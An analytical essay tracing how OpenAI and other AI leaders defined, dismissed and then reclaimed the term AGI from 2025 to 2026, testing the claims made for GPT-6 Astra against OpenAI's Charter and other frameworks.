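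Sam Altman gave his fullest explanation on 2 June 2025 (date from BigDATAwire, *AI Agents To Drive Scientific Discovery Within a Year, Altman Predicts*, 2025), at a conference held by the data company Snowflake in San Francisco. "I think mostly the question of what AGI is doesn't matter," he said, in remarks that *Slow-Walking AI Hazardous to CEO Health, Warns OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (Evans, 2025) quotes at length. He said that people define AGI differently, and that the same person often defines it differently on different occasions. He cared much less about whether somebody declared AGI in 2025, 2026 or 2028 than about "one long, beautiful, shockingly smooth, exponential arc" of progress.

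He nevertheless went on to describe two things, either of which would satisfy any test for AGI he could imagine: a system that could discover new science autonomously, or a tool so good that the world's rate of scientific discovery "quadruples or something like that".

The first option is easy to meet if small discoveries count and very hard if only great ones do. The second specifies a number, but there is no agreed way to count discoveries. Counting papers would be a bad way, since AI can write a lot of them. The second option also drops the Charter's requirement of autonomy, because a tool could make human scientists four times as productive without being autonomous. In other respects the test is harder than the Charter's, since a system could do most office work better than people and still discover nothing.

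The day before OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, Altman told journalists at a briefing that the model was a "significant step" towards AGI and felt like "a PhD level expert in any topic", Fortune (2025) reported. Within days of the release, CNBC asked him whether GPT-5 brought the world closer to AGI, and he answered, "I think it's not a super useful term."

Altman's criticism of the term in August looked badly timed, because many people had found GPT-5 disappointing. Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*, names the model's reception as one of the biggest reasons the industry stopped talking about AGI. That may well be true of the industry, but it cannot be the source of Altman's own view, since he had been saying much the same thing for nine months. GPT-5 probably explains why so many people noticed his view in August.

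### Do his reasons count against every definition?

Altman called AGI a poor term because people define it in many ways, work keeps changing, and progress is continuous. All three claims are true, but they are not all objections to the same kinds of definition.

The variety of AGI definitions is mainly a problem for people who have not picked one. Economists disagree about what a recession is, so they state which definition they are using. OpenAI picked a definition in its 2018 Charter and could have sharpened it at any time without anyone else's consent. Altman was right that the same person often defines AGI differently. OpenAI itself used the Charter's wording, then "generally smarter than humans", and then Altman's test about scientific discovery. That inconsistency is a reason to replace a vague threshold with a clearer one.

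In the CNBC interview, Altman mentioned a definition of AGI as AI that does "a significant amount of the work in the world", but said the nature of work keeps changing. If AI took over bookkeeping and the bookkeepers found other jobs, bookkeeping would become a cheap automatic service that few people would list among the world's valuable work, and the AI would get little credit for doing it. If this kept happening, AI could take over one occupation after another and never do "most" work. The Charter definition has this flaw, but it is easily fixed by using the list of occupations from a particular date, as the forecasters who use the 2025 economy do. The objection also doesn't apply to definitions based on mental abilities, because people can still do arithmetic when nobody pays them for it.

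His argument from continuous progress comes closest to ruling out any threshold. If each model is only slightly better than the one before, no single model changes everything, and any line between "not AGI" and "AGI" will separate two nearly identical systems. But a threshold on a continuous quantity can still be useful. The police need a legal alcohol limit to know when to act, even though a driver just over it is hardly more dangerous than one just under it. Continuous progress makes the exact date of AGI less important than headlines suggest, but companies, governments and contracts may still need a threshold.

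A stronger argument against the term, which Altman did not make in these remarks, is that AI's abilities are very uneven. A model can be superb at competition mathematics and poor at noticing that its instructions make no sense. It therefore passes the human level at different times for different tasks, and a single threshold has to average over them somehow. This is also a problem for Altman's picture of one smooth exponential curve, because the curve has to plot a single quantity, and he did not name one.

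In March 2025, OpenAI described the first AGI as one point in a series and presented this as a change of mind. The change was smaller than OpenAI suggested, since a 2023 OpenAI post quoted by Time had already called the first AGI "just a point along a continuum of intelligence". The Decoder reports a related objection from Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research. OpenAI had cited its cautious handling of GPT-2, a language model it released in 2019, as a product of its old way of thinking. Brundage replied that GPT-2's gradual release already followed the step-by-step approach that OpenAI was now presenting as a lesson learned.

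Altman's remark that the word had become too coarse "as we get closer" is also odd, because in 2023 he drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact. He said then that people would have to agree on a definition within a decade because systems were getting closer to AGI. The 2023 conclusion seems better, since a precise definition matters more as systems approach AGI.

### What other leaders said instead

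Dario Amodei of Anthropic disliked the word before Altman's dismissals. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay published in October 2024, he called AGI an imprecise term with too much science fiction attached, and wrote about "powerful AI" instead. He listed the properties he had in mind:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, programming and writing.
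- It can use whatever a person working remotely can use, including text, audio, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet.
- It can work by itself on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when it needs to.
- It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- Its owner can run millions of copies, which can work separately or together.
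- Each copy takes in information and acts roughly ten to a hundred times as fast as a human.

This definition is easier to check than the Charter's, mainly because it has separate parts. An outsider can measure speed, count copies and time how long a system works without help, and someone who doubts that powerful AI has arrived can name the missing property. The list also settles the question of physical work, which the Charter leaves open. The first item is weak because nobody has a test for being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, and the winners are known for a few discoveries rather than for test scores. Amodei relied on this item in March 2025, when he predicted models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners.

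"Superintelligence" was the more popular substitute. Time traces its popularity to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in a 2014 book defined it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This is a far more demanding standard than AGI, so Altman was raising the target when he wrote that OpenAI was turning to superintelligence "in the true sense of the word". Time noted that OpenAI had previously emphasised that its mission was to build AGI rather than superintelligence.

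Few people would deny that a machine met Bostrom's definition if it had cured most diseases and was also the world's best novelist. In less extreme cases, "greatly exceeds" and "virtually all" are as vague as anything in the Charter. Moving to a higher target before reaching the lower one also means the earlier promise can lapse without anyone having to say whether the company kept it.

Other companies used "superintelligence" much more loosely. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had committed the company to "building full general intelligence". In a July 2025 letter, he wrote instead about "personal superintelligence", which would help each person pursue their own goals, be creative and become a better friend. This describes a product's purpose but sets no level of ability, so it is nearly impossible to check whether Meta has achieved it. Meta could apply the label to a very good assistant,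 or withhold it from a machine that outperformed every human scientist.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has proposed two substitutes for AGI, one very easy to check and the other very hard. He suggested the easy one in 2023: testing whether an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months. The result could be checked against bank statements. The test is narrow, and an AI could pass it by luck, but it involves research, negotiation, marketing and dealing with suppliers, which is more than most benchmarks involve.

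In November 2025 Suleyman announced a Microsoft team that would pursue "humanist superintelligence". Fortune (2025) described the name as a deliberate contrast with the more technological goals of OpenAI and Meta, and quoted Suleyman as saying, "We reject narratives about a race to AGI." The term combines how capable an AI is with whether it serves people and stays under their control. A system could fail to qualify because it is too weak or because people do not control it, and the label does not distinguish between these cases. Suleyman announced the team nine days after the new agreement with OpenAI freed Microsoft to pursue AGI independently, which suggests that Microsoft had not lost interest in AGI itself.

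Some people in the industry went further and dropped the idea of generality. Daniel Saks, the chief executive of the AI company Landbase, told Goldman that the future lay in specialised models with superhuman performance in particular fields. Claims of superhuman performance in a single field are fairly easy to check. But if such performance counts as superintelligence, the word no longer describes anything like AGI, and the world has had superintelligence since at least 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess.

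Satya Nadella of Microsoft wanted to measure AI progress by economic growth rather than by what the systems could do. In his February 2025 interview with Patel, he set the test at world growth of 10 percent a year. The world economy normally grows by about 3 percent a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. At 10 percent, it would double in a little over seven years.

Nadella's test is the easiest to check, and statisticians with no stake in any AI company would do it. But the result would be hard to interpret, because growth can rise for reasons unrelated to AI. World growth reached about 6 percent in 2021 because economies were recovering from the pandemic. Growth could also stay low for years after a machine could do any job. The test would be useful for judging whether AI had transformed the economy, but a government that waited for the result before preparing for AGI would start very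 late.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, kept using the term and set a high standard for it. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities that people have, including the ability to invent. As an example, he asks whether an AI that knew only what physicists knew in the early twentieth century could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did. In September 2025, a month after Altman compared GPT-5 to a PhD-level expert, Hassabis said it was "nonsense" to call current systems PhD intelligences, because they could still fail at simple things.

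One missing ability is enough to show that a system fails this definition, but showing that a system passes would require a complete list of human cognitive abilities and a test for each. A researcher could in principle run the relativity test by training a model only on old texts, though it would be hard to keep every hint of later physics out of them. Like the others, Hassabis had a commercial interest, since a demanding definition makes rivals' claims look premature. But Google would have to meet the same definition, and he held to it while telling reporters that the world was "on the cusp" of AGI.

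### Replacing one line with several

Altman's preferred replacement for AGI was a scale. OpenAI had shown its employees five levels in July 2024, and The Decoder summarised them:

1. Chatbots, which can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners, which can solve problems at a human level.
3. Agents, which can take actions.
4. Innovators, which can come up with new inventions.
5. Organisations, meaning AI that can do the work of an entire organisation.

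Managers told employees that OpenAI was then close to level 2, which they described as solving problems as well as a person with a PhD who has no tools. Altman said the levels were meant to provide "more specific grounding on where we are". They are an improvement in that respect, because learning that a company has built an agent is more informative than learning that it is 60 percent of the way to AGI.

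Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) compared the scale to the levels used for self-driving cars. But the driving levels all measure how much of the driving the human still has to do, while OpenAI's levels measure several different things. A reasoner is good at thinking, an agent is able to act, and an organisation is a large number of workers with a way of coordinating them. There is no obvious reason why AI should reach these levels in order. Many people can run errands competently without being able to solve PhD-level problems, and the same could easily be true of an AI. An AI might also invent something useful (level 4) while being an unreliable agent (level 3).

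The levels also did not settle where AGI begins. Altman said in January 2025 that "you can find people that would call each of those AGI", so a company could announce AGI at whichever level it likes. The Decoder matched the Charter definition to level 5, which is a reasonable guess, but an AI could meet one standard without meeting the other. It might meet the Charter definition by outperforming people in most individual jobs, yet fall short of level 5 because it is bad at running a company made up of copies of itself. Or it might run a small software company perfectly and be useless at most other work.

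Google DeepMind had published a more careful scheme, "Levels of AGI", in 2023. It rates how well a system performs separately from how wide a range of tasks it can handle, whereas OpenAI's scale mixes the two. "General" here means covering a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The examples below come from the 2023 framework.

| Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
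|---|---|---|
| Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult | Voice assistants such as Siri | None yet |
| Expert: better than 90 percent of skilled adults | Image generators such as DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| Virtuoso: better than 99 percent of skilled adults | Deep Blue at chess, AlphaGo at Go | None yet |
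| Superhuman: better than every human | AlphaFold at predicting protein structures | None yet |

The percentages define which humans a system has to beat, which the Charter leaves open, and the columns keep a brilliant chess program from counting as general intelligence. The framework puts autonomy on a separate scale, which is reasonable because a system's capability is different from how much freedom people give it. The framework is easier to check than OpenAI's scale, but still not easy, because somebody has to choose the tasks, find skilled adults to compare the system with, and decide how many tasks it can fail and still count as "general".

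GPT-5 shows how much the choice of scale matters. On OpenAI's scale, the model was probably at level 3 in August 2025, since it could reason and use tools to work through a programming task. It was not yet an innovator by Altman's account, because he was still predicting scientific breakthroughs over the following two years. On Google DeepMind's grid, it clearly belonged in the general column, but its row is debatable. Altman acknowledged that GPT-5 could not keep learning on its own, and learning is one of the abilities the framework counts. A strict judge would have rated it Emerging, the lowest general level, though a more generous one might have rated it Competent.

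GPT-5 was therefore either three steps up a five-step scale or only one or two, depending on which company's scale was used. The names of the levels add to the confusion. Google DeepMind calls its lowest general level "Emerging AGI", so GPT-5 could accurately be called a kind of AGI on that scale, even though it ranked higher on the other one, where it was an agent, two levels below the top.

### The paper OpenAI did not publish

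OpenAI researchers also wrote a paper about the levels, "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities", which the company never released. The draft set out a framework for classifying AI systems by stage, in place of a single test for AGI. WIRED reported on the paper in June 2025. Its sources said that OpenAI had debated internally whether publishing the paper could make it harder for the company to later declare that it had reached AGI, and that some people cited the partnership with Microsoft as a reason to hold it back. OpenAI denied that it had delayed publication because of Microsoft.

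The worry makes sense given the contract. Suppose OpenAI had published a paper that placed its best model at level 2 of 5 and described what levels 3 to 5 required. If its board had then declared AGI a year later, Microsoft's lawyers could have cited the paper in court and asked which level the new model had reached. Without the paper, they could hold OpenAI only to the Charter's wording.

That does not prove that the contract was the reason. Companies often shelve papers because the work is weak, their authors leave or everyone gets busy with a product. The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI's denial is compatible with much of what they said, since some employees could have raised the concern without it deciding the matter. But the missing paper weakens Altman's case for the levels. He publicly recommended them in November 2024 and January 2025 as more specific than AGI, but OpenAI never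 published the paper that would have provided the detail.

### Did OpenAI drop the word because it had become inconvenient?

Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, told Goldman that Altman's dismissal of the term AGI was a way to avoid regulation while OpenAI went on building more powerful models. He compared it to "a cocaine salesman saying that it's unclear whether cocaine is really a drug". He thought it was smarter for the companies to talk about AGI only in private, with their investors.

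The term AGI was in OpenAI's mission and helped the company raise billions of dollars. AI Now Institute's *AI Generated Business* (2024), a critical study of the industry's finances, describes AGI as a "lodestar" for generative AI companies and argues that nobody can understand their business models without it. Critics say OpenAI used the term to attract money and staff, then started calling it meaningless once people might ask whether the company had achieved AGI.

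The usual reply is that researchers had objected to the term for years, most of them with nothing to gain. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* found that experts in computer science, cognitive science, policy and ethics often understood it differently. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, argued long before 2025 that human intelligence is itself specialised, so "general" is the wrong word for a machine that matches it. Christopher Symons, the chief AI scientist at the health company Lirio, told Goldman that the term had never been useful and drew resources away from more practical work. If these critics were right, Altman was late in agreeing with them, which is little reason to criticise him.

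Tegmark's explanation also fits poorly with Altman's *Reflections*, which replaced "AGI" with "superintelligence", a more alarming word and an unwise choice for someone who wanted regulators to relax. Laws also don't generally depend on the word "AGI". The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than a certain amount of computation, whatever the developer calls the model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who is worried about the same dangers as Tegmark, similarly told Goldman that "whatever you call this, it's dangerous".

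The contract does not fit neatly with the critics' story either. Until October 2025, OpenAI had something to gain from declaring AGI, so it seems strange that the company would weaken its bargaining position by publicly calling the term useless. This makes more sense if OpenAI wanted to keep the meaning open, since publishing criteria would have limited its freedom to decide later what counted as AGI. WIRED's account of the unpublished paper is the best evidence for this version of the charge.

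The researchers' objections show that Altman's complaint was reasonable, but they do not explain OpenAI's response. If vagueness had been its main concern, OpenAI would have tried to reduce it by publishing the five levels in full or adding numbers to the Charter. It did neither in 2025. In October, Altman and Pachocki instead set a date for an automated researcher, saying they preferred this to trying to "satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI", as The Decoder reported. This did not solve the problem, because they did not define the automated researcher at the time.

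## Claims in 2026 that AGI is near or here, without a formal declaration

Altman said through much of 2025 that AGI was not a very useful term. But over the following months he and Brockman kept using it, saying that OpenAI had built AGI, had almost built it or would have it soon. None of these statements was a formal declaration by the company.

### From "whooshing by" to "spiritual"

On the Big Technology Podcast in December 2025, Altman proposed that everyone agree that AGI "kinda went whooshing by". Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"* quotes him as adding, "okay, fine, we built AGIs". He described the present as a "fuzzy period" in which a growing number of people thought this had happened. In 2024 he had already predicted that AGI would arrive within five years and whoosh by with surprisingly little effect on society.

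Altman also said of AGI that "we never defined that", although OpenAI published a definition in 2018 and copied it into its contract with Microsoft. He may have meant that the field as a whole never agreed on one. To avoid the same mistake with superintelligence, he proposed defining it as a system that would do a better job than any person, even one with AI's help, as President of the United States, head of a major company or leader of a very large laboratory. This definition specifies which people the system must outperform, but the comparison with a president is unlikely to be tested.

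In a Forbes profile in early 2026, Altman said that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he told Forbes that he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", and that AGI would still take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", according to *Sam altman kinda sorta almost declares agi*. The correction changed the claim substantially, because a company that still needs a lot of breakthroughs is close to AGI only if it expects them to come quickly.

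Forbes also asked Nadella about Altman's claim. In Deep News' *Sam Altman's Expanding Empire*, a retelling of the profile, Nadella laughs, says AGI is still quite far away and adds that it isn't for him or Altman to declare. The contract then in force did leave the declaration to OpenAI, although the expert panel would have had to verify it.

Casual talk of AGI returned a few months before the companies removed the term's financial consequences. Altman had a good reason to make clear that he was speaking loosely, since a literal claim would have raised questions about the panel and Microsoft's share of revenue. But no public evidence shows that he backtracked because of the contract, and he may just have disliked how the sentence looked in print.

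The claims became more frequent as 2026 went on. Versolexis quotes Brockman as saying in the spring that it was "extremely clear" AGI would arrive "within the next couple years". He expected it to be "jagged", much better at some things than others, but still able to do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. In July, Altman told the podcast Invest Like the Best that AGI was very near and that GPT-5.6, then OpenAI's newest model, was close to the threshold, according to 龙's Chinese account of the interview, *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. On 4 August, the venture capital firm a16z published *OpenAI’s Joshua Achiam* (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026), an interview with OpenAI's chief futurist about his belief that society may already have entered an "AGI-era" without fully noticing.

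In an interview with Time on 26 August, Altman said he expected OpenAI to have an internal system by the end of 2026 that he would call AGI.

But on the Sources podcast, shortly before OpenAI launched its next model, he still called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and said a declaration would have no significance, Information Age reported. He also said on the podcast that AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close.

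### Brockman's briefing on 3 September

OpenAI trained its next model, GPT-6 Astra, on more than 100,000 specialised chips, in its largest training run to date. It promoted the model's ability to use a computer as a person does, working directly in browsers, spreadsheets and design programs. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Brockman called the model a "generational leap" at a press briefing for the launch.

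Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but suggested that people might look back on Astra as the model that brought it. He also said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He ended the briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes this account from Frederic Lardinois of The New Stack, a technology news site.

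Brockman was more direct about his own opinion, saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that he left it to readers "to decide for themselves if this qualifies for them."

His answer about a formal declaration makes some sense. While the AGI clause existed, declaring AGI had a procedure and legal effects. Without the clause, it is not obvious what would make one statement by OpenAI's president more formal than another. But OpenAI could still have announced in its own name that Astra met the Charter definition. Calling AGI a "mission concept" also seems like a reason to answer the question, because a company whose mission is to make sure AGI benefits everyone presumably needs to know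 whether AGI exists.

Altman used the word "spiritual" to take back a claim that OpenAI had basically built AGI, while Brockman used it to explain why OpenAI did not need to make the claim officially. Brockman then said he believed the claim.

Journalists covering the briefing used different definitions of AGI. The Next Web used OpenAI's looser wording, systems "generally smarter than humans". *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026), published in Fortune, said OpenAI had once defined AGI as a system able to do all economically valuable work at least as well as humans. The Charter says "most", which is a much lower bar than "all", but it also requires the system to outperform people rather than match them. Readers could easily have thought Brockman had claimed much more or much less than the Charter requires.

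In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch and published the day after it, Brockman said OpenAI had originally expected a moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". He was less sure in this interview that Astra was the decisive model, but he expected AI to "cross most people's AGI threshold" with Astra, the model before it or the one after it.

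Brockman gave a clearer reason in a later interview with a16z. He said models such as Astra had brought AI into the AGI era because they could work by themselves for long periods and operate a computer, according to IT之家's *OpenAI联合创始人布罗克曼：人类已迈入通用人工智能时代* (2026), a Chinese report from 15 September. He thought the main question would gradually shift from when AGI would arrive to how people should use and deploy it.

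This is the closest Brockman came to giving a test, and it is weaker than the Charter's. It covers the "highly autonomous" part of the Charter definition but leaves out the comparison with humans. An agent that could use any program and work all night, but made more mistakes than an ordinary office worker, would pass his test and fail the Charter's. It is hard to think of a system that would pass only the Charter's, since outperforming people at most valuable work would almost certainly require using computers and working independently for long stretches.

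His view was at least consistent with his description of AGI that spring as a high minimum level of ability across computer tasks. By that definition, a model that can operate almost any software is an obvious candidate for AGI.

### Why make the claim at all?

Siegler argued that AGI had become a marketing term and that Brockman was using it as one. He found this flippant, partly because OpenAI had done so much to make the term loaded. He expected the phrase "Welcome to the AGI era" to dominate the headlines, make people think the world was about to change overnight, and add to a growing backlash against AI.

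Toby Walsh, the chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that the term was not so meaningless to OpenAI, because the company needed to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. OpenAI was then worth more than $852 billion and preparing to sell shares to the public. The term no longer affected what OpenAI owed Microsoft, but it could still affect how investors valued the company.

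The coming share sale might also help explain why Brockman spoke only for himself. Investors can sue over a company's false statements of fact, but it is much harder to show that a personal feeling about an era was false. That is a guess, and a simpler explanation is that Brockman believed what he said and knew that many colleagues defined AGI differently. He had been interested in the subject since long before OpenAI existed, and people who have worked towards something for eleven years tend to get excited when they think they have reached it.

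### Four different claims

People arguing about the briefing often conflated four claims: that a system is AGI, that AGI will arrive by some date, that historians will date AGI's arrival to about now, and that an AGI era has begun. Different evidence would disprove each one.

If OpenAI declared that Astra met the Charter definition of AGI, a critic could refute it by showing that people still did most economically valuable work better. When Brockman said of AGI "I do think we're there," he gave no definition, so he could answer almost any counterexample by saying he meant something else. Walsh offered to eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra could not. Finding such a task would refute the claim that Astra has every human cognitive ability, which is roughly what Hassabis means by AGI. It would not refute a claim based on the Charter, because an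 AI could fail a child's puzzle and still be better than people at most economically valuable work.

Altman's forecast to Time has a clear date, but outsiders cannot check it, because it concerns a system inside OpenAI and the test is whether Altman would call that system AGI. In practice, the forecast fails only if he admits that it failed. Brockman's expectation that one of three successive models would cross most people's threshold is easier to check, although he probably did not intend it as a formal forecast. Once the model after Astra is out, a polling company could ask people whether they think AGI exists. If most said no, Brockman would have been wrong.

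According to WIRED, as quoted by Gizmodo, Brockman predicted that people would look back in a couple of years and ask, "When was it really that AGI was created?" He thought the answer would be around when he was speaking, and that it might be the model he was discussing. He would be wrong if, in 2028 or so, most informed people dated AGI to another period or thought it had still not arrived. Nobody could check this in September 2026. Even in 2028, a consensus about the date might show only that people had adopted OpenAI's name for the period.

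The claim that an AGI era has begun is the hardest to refute. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, defends it as a historical claim rather than a measurement, and points out that the first smartphone began the smartphone era without having every feature of today's phones. But the first smartphone was already a smartphone, so the comparison works only if Astra is already a basic form of AGI, which is the point in dispute. If "AGI era" means a period in which AGI exists, the claim amounts to a declaration that AGI has arrived, and the same evidence would refute it. If it means a period in which AI is approaching AGI and changing many things along the way, the claim is almost certainly true, but it could also have been true in 2023.

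### Testing Astra against the Charter

The Charter definition is the only one of OpenAI's definitions that is specific enough to test, even though each of its phrases has gaps.

"Highly autonomous" is the part of the definition that Astra comes closest to meeting. According to OpenAI, the model can lay out a circuit board, build a 3D city in a game engine and draft a tax return from a wage statement. It was also OpenAI's first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety policy. OpenAI says this means that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

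Brockman told Stratechery about another case, in which an OpenAI model worked on the design of the company's own chip. About a month before a deadline, the team had to choose between reviewing the model's improvements and letting it look for more. They let it continue, and later found that many of its changes had been on their own list of things they would never have got to. The engineers could let it continue safely because they had built a design process that let them verify the results. People had also done much of the work by choosing the goal and building the checks.

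Whether this counts as high autonomy depends partly on whether the phrase refers to what a system can do or to what people let it do. The first reading is more sensible, and it means that AGI must be able to do the work without help, even if people supervise it. Brockman said that OpenAI wants to keep human oversight and control "forever", so if the Charter required a system that actually runs without close supervision, OpenAI would be committed to never quite building one. On the first reading, Astra was highly autonomous for many tasks on a computer, though the launch demonstrations do not show that it could do a job for months.

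The evidence that GPT-6 Astra could "outperform humans" was very strong in some fields. Most of the scores below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026). The ARC-AGI-3 result with the standard setup and the scores of earlier models come from Forlini.

| Test | What it involves | Astra's score | Comparison |
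|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 98% | None given |
| ExploitBench | Turning software flaws into working attacks | 100% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 78.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3, with extra tools | Unfamiliar reasoning problems | 99.9% | Average human tester: 48% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | The same problems | 66% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 7.8%; Claude Opus 5: about 30% |

Astra beat the average human tester on ARC-AGI-3 even with the standard setup. It had also helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. This is better evidence than any benchmark because nobody could have trained it on the answers.

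The gap between the two ARC-AGI-3 scores matters for the Charter, though. Nvidia reached 100 percent on the same test by adding elaborate memory and tools to Claude Opus 5, which scores about 30 percent without them. The Charter refers to "systems", so it seems fair to count a model together with its tools. But if people must build new tools for each kind of work, the system is less autonomous and general than its best score suggests. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, called Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but said it was not claiming the model was AGI. Walsh added that the test covers a specific part of intelligence, mainly how efficiently a system adapts to something new.

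Most of these tests also have little to do with ordinary office work. Brockman said Astra could move through spreadsheets and web forms "often at superhuman speed", but an accountant also has to get the numbers right. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time and does not catch its own mistakes would complete a 200-step task without an error only about 13 percent of the time. Good agents catch many of their mistakes, so this example is too pessimistic, but it shows why an agent can succeed at nearly all short tasks and still often fail at long projects. Axios similarly said it remained to be seen how well Astra would do such advanced work in the real world without critical errors.

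A GDPval score would have been the most relevant evidence on "most economically valuable work," but TechRepublic noticed that the launch materials did not include one. OpenAI may have left it out because GPT-5.2 had already reached parity with experts, so the benchmark may no longer distinguish well between the company's best models. Still, it was an odd result to omit on the day that OpenAI's president welcomed reporters to the AGI era.

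Rebecca Johnson, a researcher in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that the phrase contains a value judgement, much as *Unsocial Intelligence* had argued. She concluded that Astra had not achieved AGI, because no definition or measurement was stable enough to judge it by. Her reason supports a slightly different conclusion, that nobody has shown whether Astra is AGI.

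### Is the definition nearly met?

A defender of Brockman's claim can make a good case from the Charter by leaving out physical work, as METR does, counting tasks rather than whole jobs, and considering what AI can do rather than what it is already doing. Computer use then becomes very important. Brockman told Stratechery that for about two years agents could use a program only if somebody had written special software to connect them, and many programs had no way to connect. An agent that works with a screen, keyboard and mouse can in principle use anything that an office worker can. That ability, combined with a model that is better than nearly everyone at mathematics and programming, makes it plausible that by September 2026 AI could do most computer-based tasks better than a typical person in the relevant job.

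The first argument against this claim is that the Charter does not exclude physical work, which Astra could not do without capable robots. Doing most of an accountant's tasks would also not make Astra an accountant, because somebody would still have to do the rest and take responsibility for the result. Brockman himself said that people should keep accountability. He also said that software engineers were working harder than ever because they felt that any time their agents sat idle was lost. This is impressive evidence that the agents are useful, but it also suggests that AI has not outperformed software engineers.

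How much work AI performs is a separate question. On the day of the briefing, only a limited set of organisations could use Astra, so it was doing almost none of the world's work. Forlini noted that AI agents operating computers were still not a regular part of most people's work, two years after Anthropic first released one. Brockman estimated that perhaps a third of Americans used ChatGPT every week, but many of them were asking questions or looking things up. If the Charter requires AI to be doing most of the valuable work, the definition was far from met. It probably does not, since "outperform" is a comparison of ability, but AI's ability is very hard to verify when nobody has tried it out in most occupations.

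The day after Astra's launch, Bauschard called it "proto-AGI" and wrote that the public evidence did not yet show that it outperformed humans at most economically valuable work. The evidence did support a narrower claim, that Astra could do a large share of the tasks people do on computers and was better than almost anyone at some of the hardest ones.

OpenAI had still not formally declared AGI by 5 December 2026, 26 days before the deadline in Altman's forecast of an internal system. But it had claimed success with its automated research intern three days after Brockman's briefing.

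## OpenAI's automated research intern, from the 2025 promise to the 2026 claim

On 6 September 2026, three days after Brockman's "AGI era" remarks, OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern. It had set this goal in October 2025, with a deadline of September 2026. OpenAI deserves some credit for publicly setting a deadline it could miss. But it had not explained beforehand exactly what the system would have to do, and the definition it gave in September is easy to meet.

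### How the wording changed

Altman and Pachocki announced the goal of an automated research intern in a livestream on 28 October 2025. In TechCrunch's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*, Bellan (2025) reported that Altman expected the intern-level assistant first and a fully automated "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. The article also quotes a description of the later system as "capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*, Pachocki intended the intern to speed up human research significantly. Altman wrote in a summary on X that it would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing.

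Neither man presented the dates as certain. Altman wrote that OpenAI "may totally fail at this goal", but thought the public should know about it because the effects could be so large. *Quotes on OpenAI's timelines to automated research*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, records a similar warning from the livestream, that "we may be completely wrong" about the dates. Both caveats were about missing the goal, and nobody mentioned that people might disagree about whether OpenAI had reached it.

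In the spring of 2026, Pachocki distinguished the two systems by how long each would work mostly autonomously. In its September announcement, OpenAI defined a research intern as a system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that a skilled person would need a few days to finish.

| When | The system due in September 2026 | The system due in March 2028 |
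|---|---|---|
| Livestream, October 2025 | An intern-level assistant that significantly speeds up human research | A "legitimate AI researcher", able to deliver larger research projects autonomously |
| Altman's post, October 2025 | An "automated AI research intern" running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs | A "true automated AI researcher" |
| Pachocki, spring 2026 | Works mostly autonomously for a shorter time | Works mostly autonomously for a longer time |
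| OpenAI, September 2026 | Does "well-defined research tasks under human direction", some of them a few days long | An "automated AI researcher that can work under human supervision" |

### Did OpenAI redefine "intern"?

The September 2026 definition counts as a redefinition only if OpenAI had defined "intern" before. In October 2025 it had given a name, a date, a purpose and an amount of hardware, and the new definition leaves out the purpose and the hardware. Leaving out the hardware hardly matters, since an intern that needs fewer chips is no worse. The missing purpose matters more, because a system could complete well-defined tasks without speeding up research if people spent as long checking its work as they would have spent doing it. OpenAI did write in the September post that agents were "meaningfully accelerating research progress", but it described this as an impression that many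 employees shared and did not make it part of the test.

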